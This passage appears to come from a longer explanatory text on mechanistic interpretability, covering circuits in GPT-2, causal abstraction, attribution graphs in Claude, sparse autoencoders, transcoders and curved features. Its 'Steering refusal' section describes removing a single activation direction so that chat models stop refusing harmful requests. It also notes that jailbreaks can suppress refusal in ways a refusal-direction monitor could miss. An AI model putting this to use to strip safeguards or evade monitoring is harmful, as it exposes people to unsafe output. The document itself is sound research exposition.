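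Restoration can also miss components that come early in a circuit. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An early attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a later neuron responds to the combination. Restoring only the neuron brings back "Prize" even though the head stays corrupted, because the neuron's saved value already includes the head's contribution.

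Real networks have something like OR gates, because some components do little until others fail. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a 2023 study by McGrath and colleagues in which such backups made up for about 70% of what a removed component had contributed, so a removal test would have shown only about 30% of the component's normal effect.

### The indirect-object circuit

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) provided the example that most later work on circuits refers to. They studied how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 144 attention heads, completes sentences like the one about Mary and John. The task is to name the indirect object, the person who receives the drink. They generated the sentences from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. Over 100,000 sentences, the model gave the right name a higher logit than the other name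 99.3% of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching, which changes a component's activation only along the route to one chosen later component. This separates a head's direct effect on the output from its effect through other heads. Three heads near the end of the network directly favoured the right name. On average, these heads put 0.59 of their attention on it, which suggested that they copy whatever name they attend to. To check this, the researchers calculated what each head would write if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They called the three heads "name movers".

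One step further back, they found four heads that influence where the name movers attend. When they patched these four, the name movers attended more to "John". The four heads relied on earlier ones that detect when a name has already appeared. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, discard the one that occurs twice, and output the one that remains. The full circuit has 26 heads in seven groups, including two heads that make the right answer less likely.

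"Interpretability in the Wild" tested the circuit's faithfulness by replacing the activations of all heads outside it with averages from similar sentences that contained three unrelated names. This keeps the grammar but removes any information about which name is repeated. The circuit's logit difference was 87% of the full model's, a gap of 0.46. The test left the MLPs intact, and the model couldn't do the task at all when every MLP after the first was removed, so the circuit describes only part of the computation.

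High faithfulness was easy to achieve. A smaller circuit, without the backups or the two opposing heads, came within 0.1 of the full model. When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads compensated. Someone relying on that test alone might have concluded that the name movers hardly matter.

They therefore added a completeness test, removing the same heads from the circuit and the full model and comparing the two again. If the circuit leaves out a backup head, removing the others should harm the full model less. The results stayed close when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. But when they searched for the set that produced the largest difference, they found gaps of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. It passed a minimality test, because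 for every head in it they found conditions under which removing that head changed the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference.

In their last test, they used the circuit to predict a mistake. If the model finds the answer by discarding the repeated name, repeating both names should cause errors. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives away the milk, and the model preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was 0.4%. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could have found these prompts without knowing the circuit. Still, this is probably better evidence for their account than the 87%, because they used the account to predict a specific failure, and the control showed that adding a sentence wasn't enough to cause it.

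### Testing a candidate algorithm

Wang and colleagues found the heads first and described the algorithm afterwards. In causal abstraction, researchers instead propose an algorithm first and then test whether the network responds to interventions as the algorithm would. This can show more than ablation. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues point out that ablation may reveal that a network uses a concept but not how.

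The method needs an algorithm with named variables, and an alignment that says which activations stand for each variable and how to translate their values. The test itself is an interchange intervention, another name for activation patching. The researcher runs the network on a base input, but sets the activations aligned with variable $V$ to the values they take on a different input, the source. The researcher then makes the same swap in the algorithm and compares the outputs. Interchange intervention accuracy is the proportion of swaps on which they agree:

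$$\mathrm{IIA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(b,\,s)} \mathbf{1}\big[\,\text{network}_{V \leftarrow s}(b) = \text{algorithm}_{V \leftarrow s}(b)\,\big].$$

Here $b$ is the base, $s$ is the source, $N$ is the number of pairs, and $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the outputs agree and 0 otherwise.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example small enough to check by hand. The algorithm stores one input as $V_1$ and the other as $V_2$, and returns "true" if both are true. The network receives $x_1$ and $x_2$, each 0 or 1, and computes

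$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2, \qquad O = h_1 + h_2 - 1.8.$$

It returns "true" if $O$ is above zero, which gives the right answer for all four inputs.

The obvious alignment pairs $h_1$ with $V_1$ and $h_2$ with $V_2$. With (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source, swapping $V_1$ makes both variables true in the algorithm, so it returns "true". In the network, $h_1$ takes the value 0.60 from the source and $h_2$ keeps the value 0.94 from the base, so $O$ is −0.26 and the network returns "false". This is the only disagreement among the 16 possible swaps of $V_1$. The accuracy is therefore high, at about 94%, even though each neuron mixes both inputs and neither stands for a single variable.

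Rotating the activations by 20 degrees separates the inputs again. The new coordinates are $y_1 = 0.94h_1 + 0.34h_2$, which equals $x_1$, and $y_2 = -0.34h_1 + 0.94h_2$, which equals $x_2$. Swapping $y_1$ in the example and rotating back gives $O = 0.08$, so the network now returns "true", as the algorithm does. With this alignment the accuracy is 100%.

In a real network nobody knows the right rotation in advance. Distributed alignment search learns one by gradient descent while leaving the network's weights fixed. If $R$ is the rotation and $P$ keeps only the coordinates assigned to the variable, the patched activation is

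$$h' = R^{-1}\big((I - P)\,R\,h_b + P\,R\,h_s\big),$$

where $h_b$ and $h_s$ are the activations on the base and the source, and $I$ is the identity matrix. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes the method as activation patching in a transformed basis.

Geiger, Wu and colleagues tried the method on a small network that had learned to compare two pairs of objects. The right answer is "true" if both pairs match or neither does. Their candidate algorithm checks each pair and then compares the two results. The search found alignments with accuracies of up to 1.00, while a brute-force search over groups of neurons reached at most 0.60. The method could also reject an algorithm, since one that stored the identity of the first object never scored above 0.55, close to chance. These figures are somewhat inflated, because they are the best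 of three runs and were measured on the same data used to train the rotation.

A description can also be misleading even when it scores perfectly. In a second experiment, the team used a version of BERT that judges whether one sentence follows from another. They found a subspace that seemed to represent whether one word entails another, as "taxi" entails "car", with an accuracy of 1.00. But they could then split that subspace almost perfectly into one part for each word, so BERT had stored the two words there rather than the relation between them. The same check on the object-comparison network found no such split, so that network does seem to represent whether two objects are equal.

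Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability at Scale*, extended the method to Alpaca, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. They asked it to say yes only if a price fell between two limits, such as $1.30 and $8.55. They wrote four algorithms that would solve the task and tested how well each matched the model.

| Algorithm | Best accuracy | Accuracy with a random rotation |
|---|---|---|
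| Check the lower limit as a separate step | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| Check both limits as separate steps | 0.85 or higher | about 0.50 |
| Measure the distance from the midpoint | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |
| Treat the range as one variable | about 0.72 | about 0.60 |

Alpaca answered 85% of the questions correctly, so the two algorithms that check limits matched it about as well as any correct algorithm could. The random-rotation scores are an important comparison because the learned rotation had 16.8 million adjustable parameters, and a score of 0.72 would look better without that comparison.

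Interchange accuracy also depends on which swaps researchers try. *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the theory of causal abstraction doesn't specify which interventions to evaluate. Even for a fixed set of swaps, researchers usually test only a sample. For that problem, *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) offers statistical guarantees that hold no matter when the researcher stops testing.

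### Attribution graphs

The most ambitious use of interventions so far is Anthropic's work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, which includes the refusal circuits described earlier. Lindsey and colleagues use their substitute model to trace diagrams called attribution graphs, each of which covers a single prompt. The full graphs are complicated, so the team groups units with similar roles by hand, then activates, suppresses or swaps the groups in the original model.

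In one case, researchers asked the model for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph suggested that the model first identifies Texas and then uses it to reach "Austin". When the researchers suppressed the Texas units and activated units for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This result is much more informative than a wrong answer after suppressing the Texas units alone, because many kinds of damage could spoil the answer. Only a model that looks up a capital from a state should give the capital of whichever state the researchers insert.

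However, the successes come from a selected group of prompts. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. An experiment that confirms a graph is good evidence about that prompt, but the method often produces no graph worth testing.

### Steering refusal

The best-known steering result comes from *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi et al., 2024). Arditi and colleagues constructed a single direction in the residual stream from average activations, much as Joad and colleagues later did. They removed it at every layer and token position while chat models responded to 100 harmful requests. The models had refused nearly all of these requests, but with the direction removed they largely stopped refusing and gave unsafe answers. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless requests.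 Arditi and colleagues concluded that the direction was necessary and sufficient for refusal.

Later work supports the effect but complicates the conclusion. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes experiments by Zhao and colleagues that separated a direction for harmfulness from one for refusal. The two directions appear at different token positions. A jailbreak can suppress refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful, so a developer who monitored only the refusal direction could miss such a request.

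Joad and colleagues' ablation left many other kinds of refusal in place, which narrows the conclusion further. Their measurements suggest that those refusals remained because the directions for safety and content-policy refusals are more similar to one another than to the directions for refusals based on missing information or a missing ability. "Refusal" in the 2024 result therefore means refusal of harmful requests.

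### The scope of a causal claim

Joshi and colleagues hold that interventions support claims about how a particular edit changes a particular measure over a particular set of prompts. For the indirect-object circuit, the edit replaces the output of every head outside the circuit with its average on three-name sentences. Over prompts from 15 templates, 87% of the average logit difference remains. This is a causal finding that no probe could have established, but it doesn't show that the circuit is the only correct explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) found that several incompatible circuits and algorithms could pass the same tests perfectly in very small networks.

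Leaving out the edit, the prompts or the measure turns the finding into a broader claim that nobody has tested. The kind of edit mattered because Wang and colleagues got noisy results when they set heads to zero instead of to their averages. The prompts also mattered. When the team repeated Mary's name, the heads that normally attend to the second "John" also attended to the second "Mary". The experiments behind the circuit couldn't have revealed this because none of the original sentences mentioned her twice.

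## Neurons and sparse features as the units of analysis

Before researchers can patch or ablate part of a network, they have to choose which kind of part to study. The neuron is the obvious candidate. A network's architecture fixes which neurons it has, so everyone who studies the same network finds the same ones without training a second model.

ReLU also makes the network's computation depend on the neuron axes. It turns the activation (1, −1) into (1, 0). Rotating the activation by 45 degrees first gives (1.41, 0), which ReLU leaves unchanged, so rotating back gives (1, −1). The results differ even though rotation preserves lengths and angles. Researchers call axes like these a privileged basis. A privileged basis makes training more likely to align features with neurons, but doesn't guarantee it.

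### Interpretable units in image networks

The early evidence was encouraging. Barez and colleagues recount that researchers in 2015 and 2016 searched recurrent networks by hand and found neurons that tracked quotation marks, brackets and line length. Much of the detailed work that followed was on image networks, where a "unit" usually means a filter that applies the same weights at every position in the image.

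In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) studied units that respond to curves in InceptionV1, an image classifier. The units come in families whose members each prefer a different orientation. When the team rotated an image, one detector became less active as the next became more active. The team could read a curve-detection algorithm from the weights, and when they set weights by hand to implement it, the result behaved much like the original. This is better evidence than a set of example images, because a wrong account of the weights would probably have produced a bad detector. A later article, *Curve Detectors*, concludes that any secondary function of these units would have to be rare.

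In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2020) studied all 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network that sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. For each unit, they marked the image regions where its activation was in the top 1% and compared them with the regions where a separate model had found a given object, part, material or colour. They scored each match by dividing the area where the two regions overlapped by the total area the two covered together. With a cut-off of 4%, the units matched 51 kinds of object, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. One unit matched aeroplanes, although nobody had given the network a label for them.

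Bau and colleagues then set units to zero. The four that mattered most for recognising ski resorts detected snow, mountains, houses and trees.

| Units removed | Accuracy on ski resorts (%, chance is 50) | Accuracy over all 365 classes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 81.4 | 53.3 |
| The 20 most important for ski resorts | 53.5 | 52.6 |
| The other 492 | 77.7 | 2.1 |

Removing the top four units lowered the ski-resort score to 64.0%. Results for other classes were similar. The team also removed 20 "tree" units from a network that generates pictures of churches. This deleted more than half of the tree pixels, and the network filled in the parts of the buildings that the trees had hidden.

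The labels are rougher than these results suggest. *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) examined an earlier version of the method and noted that even the best examples displayed overlapped with their concept by at most 30%. In the supposedly most interpretable network, only a small fraction of units exceeded 4% overlap. The aeroplane unit had only 9% overlap, but a simple threshold on its activation separated aeroplanes from other objects in a different set of photographs with 85.6% balanced accuracy. A unit can therefore outline an object badly and still detect it fairly well. Zhou, Bau and colleagues (2017), in *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection*, also found that the units were more interpretable than random axes for the same space, as one would expect if the neuron axes are special.

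### Selective units and important units

A unit that responds to one kind of thing is easy to name, but it may not be important. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, compared the two properties. They defined a unit's selectivity as

$$\frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{-\max}},$$

where $\mu_{\max}$ is its average activation on the class that excites it most and $\mu_{-\max}$ is its average on all the others. A unit that averages 3 on dogs and 1 on everything else scores 0.5. The team then ablated units one at a time and measured the damage. In a network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between selectivity and damage was only 0.095. In networks for small colour photographs it was −0.428, so the more selective units tended to matter less.

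They also trained 200 networks on the same photographs. The five that did best on new images held up better when units were removed than the five that did worst. The better networks seemed to distribute their computation across more units, so a researcher who studied only the units that were easiest to name might be studying the wrong ones.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, replied that average accuracy hid the damage to individual classes. When they removed a unit that responds to beds from a scene classifier, overall accuracy only went from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23% on youth hostels and by 15% on bedrooms. With 365 classes, a large drop in two of them hardly changes the average. Zhou and colleagues confirmed that a unit's selectivity is a poor predictor of overall damage, but found that it predicts the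 largest damage in any one class well. The two sets of results are compatible, and the second is more relevant to someone who wants to know what a particular unit does.

Ablation can't show whether a network had to develop selective units. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes a test by Leavitt and Morcos, who added a penalty for selectivity during training. They found that networks don't need to learn selectivity and sometimes perform better without it. This counts against a general law that networks need selective neurons. It counts less against using selective neurons to explain a network that did develop them, because that explanation doesn't depend on what another network could have done.

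Neuroscientists had already had a similar debate. According to Hu and colleagues, early researchers hoped that cells selective for faces or bars would explain how the brain represents objects, but attention later moved to the information that many cells carry jointly. In a 2013 study of the prefrontal cortex, Rigotti and colleagues could still decode the details of a task after excluding the individually selective neurons. This is only a decoding result, but it means that a search for selective cells would have missed information in the other neurons. Hu and colleagues don't conclude that the neuron is the wrong unit, and they cite the ablations by Bau and colleagues as evidence in its favour. They recommend treating the choice of unit as a hypothesis to test against larger and smaller units.

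### From neurons to directions

Polysemantic neurons are a more serious problem for the neuron view. InceptionV1 has one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Olah and colleagues point out that if a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, which nobody can examine separately.

The alternative starts from the linear representation hypothesis, which *Scaling Monosemanticity* (Templeton, Conerly and colleagues, 2024) describes as the idea that networks represent meaningful concepts as directions in activation space. Under this hypothesis, an activation is roughly a weighted sum of these directions plus a constant offset, and an SAE's decoder rebuilds it in that form. A neuron represents a single feature in the special case where the feature's direction lies along that neuron's axis.

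The hypothesis could be false, since a network might store a property in a more complicated arrangement, but it is hard to refute. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes an apparent counterexample from Li and colleagues, in which features did not seem to be directions. Nanda and colleagues then reinterpreted the result using different features, which were directions. Their reinterpretation may well have been right. But if researchers can redefine the features whenever linearity fails, the hypothesis needs an independent check on which features to expect.

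Superposition makes feature directions hard to find because there are more of them than neurons. Suppose a layer has two neurons and stores three features, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The activation (1.2, 1.6) can be described as infinitely many combinations of these features. It could be the first two at strengths 1.2 and 1.6, or the third at strength 2, which is the only description that uses a single feature.

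Sparsity can also reveal the feature directions. If only one of the three features is present at a time, a plot of many activations shows three rays from the origin, one along each feature's direction. If all three usually occur together, the points fill the whole quadrant and the third direction is hard to see.

Superposition is useful only when features are rarely active. If it is what makes neurons polysemantic, then a sparse method should be able to recover the hidden features, as *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023) argues.

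Bricken and colleagues found that a neuron can come to have several meanings even without superposition. Suppose a model has one neuron, which is either on or off, and must represent four equally common features that never occur together, each of which determines a different next token. If the neuron comes on only for feature A, the model can predict the token after A with certainty, but must otherwise divide its probability equally among three tokens, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron comes on for both A and B, the model always divides its probability between two tokens, and the loss is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. Training therefore favours the neuron with two meanings. The team had tried to train language models to have neurons with one meaning each by forcing their activations to be sparse, and this result helped persuade them to decompose trained models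 instead.

*Towards Monosemanticity* uses sparse autoencoders (SAEs) partly because they are weak. A more powerful algorithm might find features that the model cannot access, whereas an SAE's encoder is about as simple as one of the model's own MLP layers.

### What the first large dictionaries contained

Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a one-layer transformer with 512 MLP neurons, and focused on a dictionary of 4,096 latents. One latent responded to Arabic script, which made up 0.13% of the training tokens but 81% of the tokens on which the latent was active. At high activations the figure was 98%. No neuron responded similarly; when the team searched for neurons with Arabic script among their 20 strongest examples, they found only one, and it had a single such example.

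The latent also affected the output, since setting it to zero made the model worse at predicting Arabic text. Bricken and colleagues consider results like this important evidence because an SAE is trained only on activations, without information about their later effects. The training therefore doesn't optimize a latent's effects to match the text that activates it.

*Towards Monosemanticity* picked the Arabic latent because it was easy to check, so the paper also compared latents and neurons more broadly. A human annotator scored each one on how consistently and specifically it could be interpreted. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant the annotator couldn't suggest an interpretation. In another test, a language model read a description of a latent or neuron and judged which tokens it would make more likely. The model was right 74% of the time for latents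 and 58% for neurons, where guessing would score 50%.

The team replaced the layer's real activations with the SAE's reconstruction to measure how much of the layer the dictionary captured. The model's loss rose by 21% of the increase that removing the MLP would cause, so the dictionary recovered 79% of the MLP's contribution. A dictionary of 131,072 latents recovered 94.5%. Bricken and colleagues warned that the remainder might be a long tail of rare features that each explain very little.

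It was unclear whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would work on a large model. Templeton and colleagues tried them on Claude 3 Sonnet, which Anthropic was then selling, using activations from the middle of the network. Their three SAEs had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents, with fewer than 300 active on an average token. One latent responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, although the SAE was trained only on text. Others responded to insecure code, deception or flattery, and changing their activations changed the model's output correspondingly.

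Anthropic was interested in such latents partly for safety reasons, but Templeton and colleagues cautioned against reading much into their existence, since knowing about lies is different from telling them. The dictionaries' reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, leaving up to 35% unexplained. In the largest dictionary, about 65% of the latents were dead, meaning they were never active on a sample of 10 million tokens, which left around 12 million in use. The team also said they had no rigorous way to tell whether the latents faithfully captured the model's computation.

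### Transcoders

An SAE describes the activations at one point in a network, which makes circuits hard to trace. An MLP usually sits between one layer's latents and the next, and a typical latent draws on many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. *Transcoders find interpretable LLM feature circuits* proposes replacing the MLP with a transcoder. A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it is trained to predict the MLP's output from the MLP's input, using a wide layer of latents, few of which are active at once.

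Influence between latents then becomes easy to calculate. Suppose latent $i$ in an early transcoder writes to the residual stream along $d_i$, and latent $j$ in a later one reads along $e_j$. Leaving out attention and rescaling, latent $i$ adds

$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

to the input of latent $j$, where $z_i$ is the activation of latent $i$. If the product in brackets is 0.5 and $z_i$ is 4, the contribution is 2. Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The product in brackets comes from the transcoders' weights, so it describes a connection that holds for every input.

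In a cross-layer transcoder, each latent can contribute to the outputs of several later MLPs. Lindsey and colleagues used one to build the substitute model behind their graphs of Claude 3.5 Haiku. Goodfire's *Replicating Circuit Tracing for a Simple Mechanism* distinguishes two ways of using one. Researchers can replace every MLP's output with the transcoder's prediction, but errors may build up. Or they can add back the error on a given prompt, so that each MLP's output exactly matches the original. The second method keeps the model's behaviour, but nobody has interpreted the added error.

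Transcoders also make it easier to mistake the imitation's computation for the original model's, since a different computation could produce the same outputs. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) warns that circuits built on a learned set of units may partly reflect the choice of units.

By 2026 researchers could use both tools without training their own. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the insides of models, offers Gemma Scope 2, a collection of SAEs and transcoders that Google DeepMind trained for its Gemma 3 models. The site can also draw graphs for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model. These graphs combine transcoders with similar units for attention, so a user can see which latents made the model attend from one position to another.

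### Circuits made of neurons

With so much effort going into dictionaries, few people had checked how well plain neurons would do the same job. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, noticed that earlier comparisons were unfair because they compared SAE latents with the coordinates of the MLP's output. Those coordinates are not a privileged basis, because the MLP's second matrix has already mixed the neurons. The fair comparison is with the activations just before that matrix.

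Arora and colleagues tested this on Llama 3.1 8B with pairs of phrases such as "The parents" and "The parent", which call for "are" and "is". They scored each neuron by

$$\big(v(x) - v(x')\big)\,\frac{\partial m}{\partial v},$$

where $v(x)$ and $v(x')$ are its activations on the two phrases and $m$ is the logit for the right verb minus the logit for the wrong one. The score estimates how much of the preference for the right verb passes through that neuron. Gradients can be unreliable in a deep network, so the team computed them in a simplified version of the model, which holds the attention weights and parts of the other nonlinear functions at their values for that input.

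They kept the highest-scoring neurons, replaced the rest with their averages, and ran the original model on new phrases. They also did the reverse, replacing only the neurons in the circuit. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved the model's preference almost completely, and replacing them almost removed it. With an older scoring method, circuits made of neurons were already about 100 times smaller than circuits made of MLP outputs. They were still somewhat larger than circuits made of SAE latents, but the new scores closed that gap.

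The team then repeated the question about the capital of the state containing Dallas on the chat version of the same model. Using their method, they found 257 neurons and chose 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups by using a transcoder on a different model. Suppressing the Texas neurons made the model name the capitals of other states. For most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

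This is a strong result for neurons, because they reproduce a showcase finding without a second model or any reconstruction error. It doesn't show that each neuron has one meaning, since two hundred neurons could control verb agreement while also doing a dozen other things on other text. Some of the descriptions in the Texas circuit fit loosely. One of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston, and one of the "say Austin" neurons responds to words ending in "un". Arora and colleagues say that a reasonably full circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily. They conclude that anyone proposing a new kind of dictionary should compare it with MLP neurons first, which seems hard to dispute on this evidence.

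### The ideal of canonical units

Many researchers hoped that SAEs would provide the right list of a network's parts, not just a convenient way to draw circuits. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann et al., 2025) defines this ideal as a canonical set of units, which is unique (it has no rival versions), complete (it leaves out nothing that the network represents) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones).

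Neurons do well on the first two conditions, uniqueness and completeness, because a trained network has exactly one set of them and together they determine the MLP's output without error. They fail the third, atomicity, because a neuron that responds to both cats and cars can be divided into parts. Researchers hoped that SAEs would provide atomic units that were still unique and complete.

Training for sparsity doesn't obviously produce atomic latents. Leask and colleagues imagine a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A dictionary with six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a dictionary with nine, one for each coloured shape, would both be complete, but only the first would be atomic. Suppose the "blue" and "square" directions are perpendicular and each has length one. With six latents, a blue square activates two of them at strength 1, for a sparsity penalty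 of 2. With nine, it activates one latent at strength $\sqrt{2}$, for a penalty of about 1.41. If the dictionary is large enough, training will therefore favour the nine latents.

Bricken and colleagues were more hopeful. When they enlarged their dictionary from 512 latents to 4,096, three more specific latents replaced a single latent for base64 (a way of writing data as letters and digits). They conjectured that an unlimited dictionary would return an idealised set of "true features", and that smaller dictionaries give a coarser summary of the same set. They left open whether networks are really made of features or whether features are just a convenient description. If the conjecture is right, dictionary size only sets the level of detail. Otherwise, dictionaries of different sizes may yield conflicting sets of parts, and the researcher's choice of size would partly determine which parts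 they find.

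## Subspaces and curved shapes as the units of analysis

Colours and shapes are separate categories, so each can naturally have its own direction. The days of the week, however, are ordered in a loop, and some researchers argue that networks store properties like this in several dimensions at once. If so, the direction of a single neuron or SAE latent would be only part of the unit of analysis.

### A circle of seven days

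Suppose a network places the days of the week on a line, with Monday at 0 and Sunday at 6. Moving forward one day adds 1, except on Sunday, when it subtracts 6. No other choice of positions lets a single linear rule, $x \mapsto ax + b$, move every day to the next. Seven moves must return each day to its starting point, so $a^7 = 1$ and therefore $a = 1$. Seven moves then add $7b$, so $b$ must be 0, and the rule leaves every day where it is.

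Two dimensions are enough. Number the days from 0 for Monday, and place day $d$ at $(\cos(2\pi d/7),\ \sin(2\pi d/7))$:

| | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First coordinate | 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |
| Second coordinate | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.43 | −0.43 | −0.97 | −0.78 |

Adding $k$ days is now a rotation by $\theta = 2\pi k/7$:

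$$x' = x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta, \qquad y' = x\sin\theta + y\cos\theta.$$

For two days after Saturday, $\cos\theta = -0.22$ and $\sin\theta = 0.97$. Substituting Saturday's coordinates gives (1, 0) up to rounding, which is Monday. The wrap-around at the end of the week needs no special treatment.

A network could instead give each day its own direction and use a linear map to permute the seven directions. That would take seven dimensions, and Monday would be no closer to Tuesday than to Thursday.

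### Irreducible features

Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for circles like this in real models in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*. They accept that an activation is a sum of features and dispute only that every feature is one-dimensional. A circle still lies in a flat plane, which has two dimensions.

Any two one-dimensional features can be listed together as a two-dimensional one, so Engels and colleagues needed a test for features that belong together. They call a feature reducible if some rotation and shift splits it into two parts that are either statistically independent or never active at the same time. Latitude and longitude might be an example of independent parts, and dog breeds of parts that are never active together. A feature that can't be split this way is irreducible.

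Real activations rarely fit such definitions exactly, so the team measured degrees of reducibility. One measure is how often a feature can be close to zero along some line of projection while it is active. If seven equally common breeds each have a perpendicular direction, the coordinate for one breed is zero whenever any of the other six appears, which is 86% of the time. On the day circle, the points that project to zero lie on a straight line, and a line crosses a circle at most twice. A narrow enough band around that line can therefore hold at most two of the seven days, or 29%.

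To find candidates, the team grouped SAE latents with similar directions and plotted what each group reconstructed. In GPT-2, the groups for days of the week, months of the year and years of the twentieth century formed circles, and all three ranked among the 28 most irreducible of the 1,000 groups. Mistral 7B also had circles for days and months.

The intervention test used prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", covering all 49 combinations of seven days and seven durations. Mistral 7B answered 31 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On a similar task with months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. At the token for the starting day, Engels and colleagues replaced the model's position on the circle with the ideal coordinates of a different day. They set the rest of that activation to its average over all prompts, so that no other copy of the original day in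 it could interfere. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new day almost as much as replacing the layer's whole activation with one from a prompt about the new day.

They also tried points inside and outside the circle in Mistral, and the answers suggested that the model uses the angle to determine the day. These tests are better evidence for the circle than the swaps alone, which tested only seven points.

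GPT-2 has the circles, but it answered only 8 of the 49 day questions correctly, when guessing among the days would get about 7. So a clear shape in a model's activations doesn't guarantee that the model can do arithmetic with it. Engels and colleagues also found few other multidimensional features they could interpret, and they don't know whether such features are rare or their search missed them.

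### A curve for counting characters

The most detailed case is *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2026), which Anthropic first published in October 2025. A manifold is, loosely, a smooth shape such as a curve or a curved surface. The team studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts line breaks in fixed-width text. In one prompt, the lines are at most 50 characters long and the current one has reached 42. Adding "tin" would bring it to 46, but "aluminum" would bring it to 51, so the model should start a new line before "aluminum". It has to compute this from tokens, which don't come with character counts.

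After the second layer, a linear probe predicts the number of characters so far with an $R^2$ of 0.985 (where 1 is perfect), but the model does not store the count along just one direction. When Gurnee and colleagues averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150, the averages formed a twisting curve, and capturing 95% of their variance took six dimensions. The count alone still specifies a position on the curve.

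The model compares this count with the width of earlier lines, which it stores on a similar curve at the newline tokens. Certain attention heads, which the team calls boundary heads, make the comparison by rotating one curve against the other. In an idealised version with a plain circle, let each character advance the angle by 2 degrees, and let the head add 10 degrees to the count. The match between a count $i$ and a line width $w$ is then

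$$\cos(2i + 10 - 2w),$$

with angles in degrees. For a width of 50 it is greatest at a count of 45, so the head attends most to the earlier newline when five characters remain. With one dimension, the head could only multiply the two numbers, and the product would keep growing past the end of the line.

The plain circle separates nearby counts poorly, since the match at a count of 42 is still 0.995, hardly lower than the peak. The extra bends in the real curve separate them more sharply. The model also combines several boundary heads with different offsets. One responds similarly whether 5 or 17 characters remain, but the others distinguish the two cases.

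When Gurnee and colleagues ablated the six-dimensional subspace, the model's predictions became much worse only where the next token was a newline. In the "aluminum" prompt, they subtracted the average activation for a count of 42 and added the average for another count. Doing this within the six dimensions was enough to change whether the model broke the line.

They also used their account to predict a mistake the model would make. Some of the counting heads attend to the string "@@" in records of code changes, where it can mark a new place to start counting. Inserting "@@" into the "aluminum" prompt, without making the line longer, diverted the attention of those heads and disrupted the model's newline prediction. Most of 180 other two-character strings had a moderate effect and usually left the newline as the top prediction. The most disruptive strings also came mostly from code.

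Dictionaries are still useful. Gurnee and colleagues first tried to understand the task with probes and patching alone and made little progress, partly because they didn't know which quantities to look for. They found the curve after noticing ten latents, each active over a different range of counts. These latents reconstruct the curve well, usually with two or three active at a time. The team regards the latents and the curve as two valid descriptions of one object, but says the latents carry a "complexity tax" because they turn a single rotation into many separate interactions.

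### Why dictionaries break curves into pieces

The sparsity penalty explains why an SAE would use so many latents for one curve. Latents can't have negative values, but four of them, one for each direction along the two axes, can rebuild every point on the day circle. Tuesday activates two of these latents, at 0.62 and 0.78, for a penalty of 1.40, and the average over the week is about 1.27. With seven latents, one pointing at each day, every day has a penalty of 1. If the dictionary has room, training favours the seven latents, although the circle has only two dimensions.

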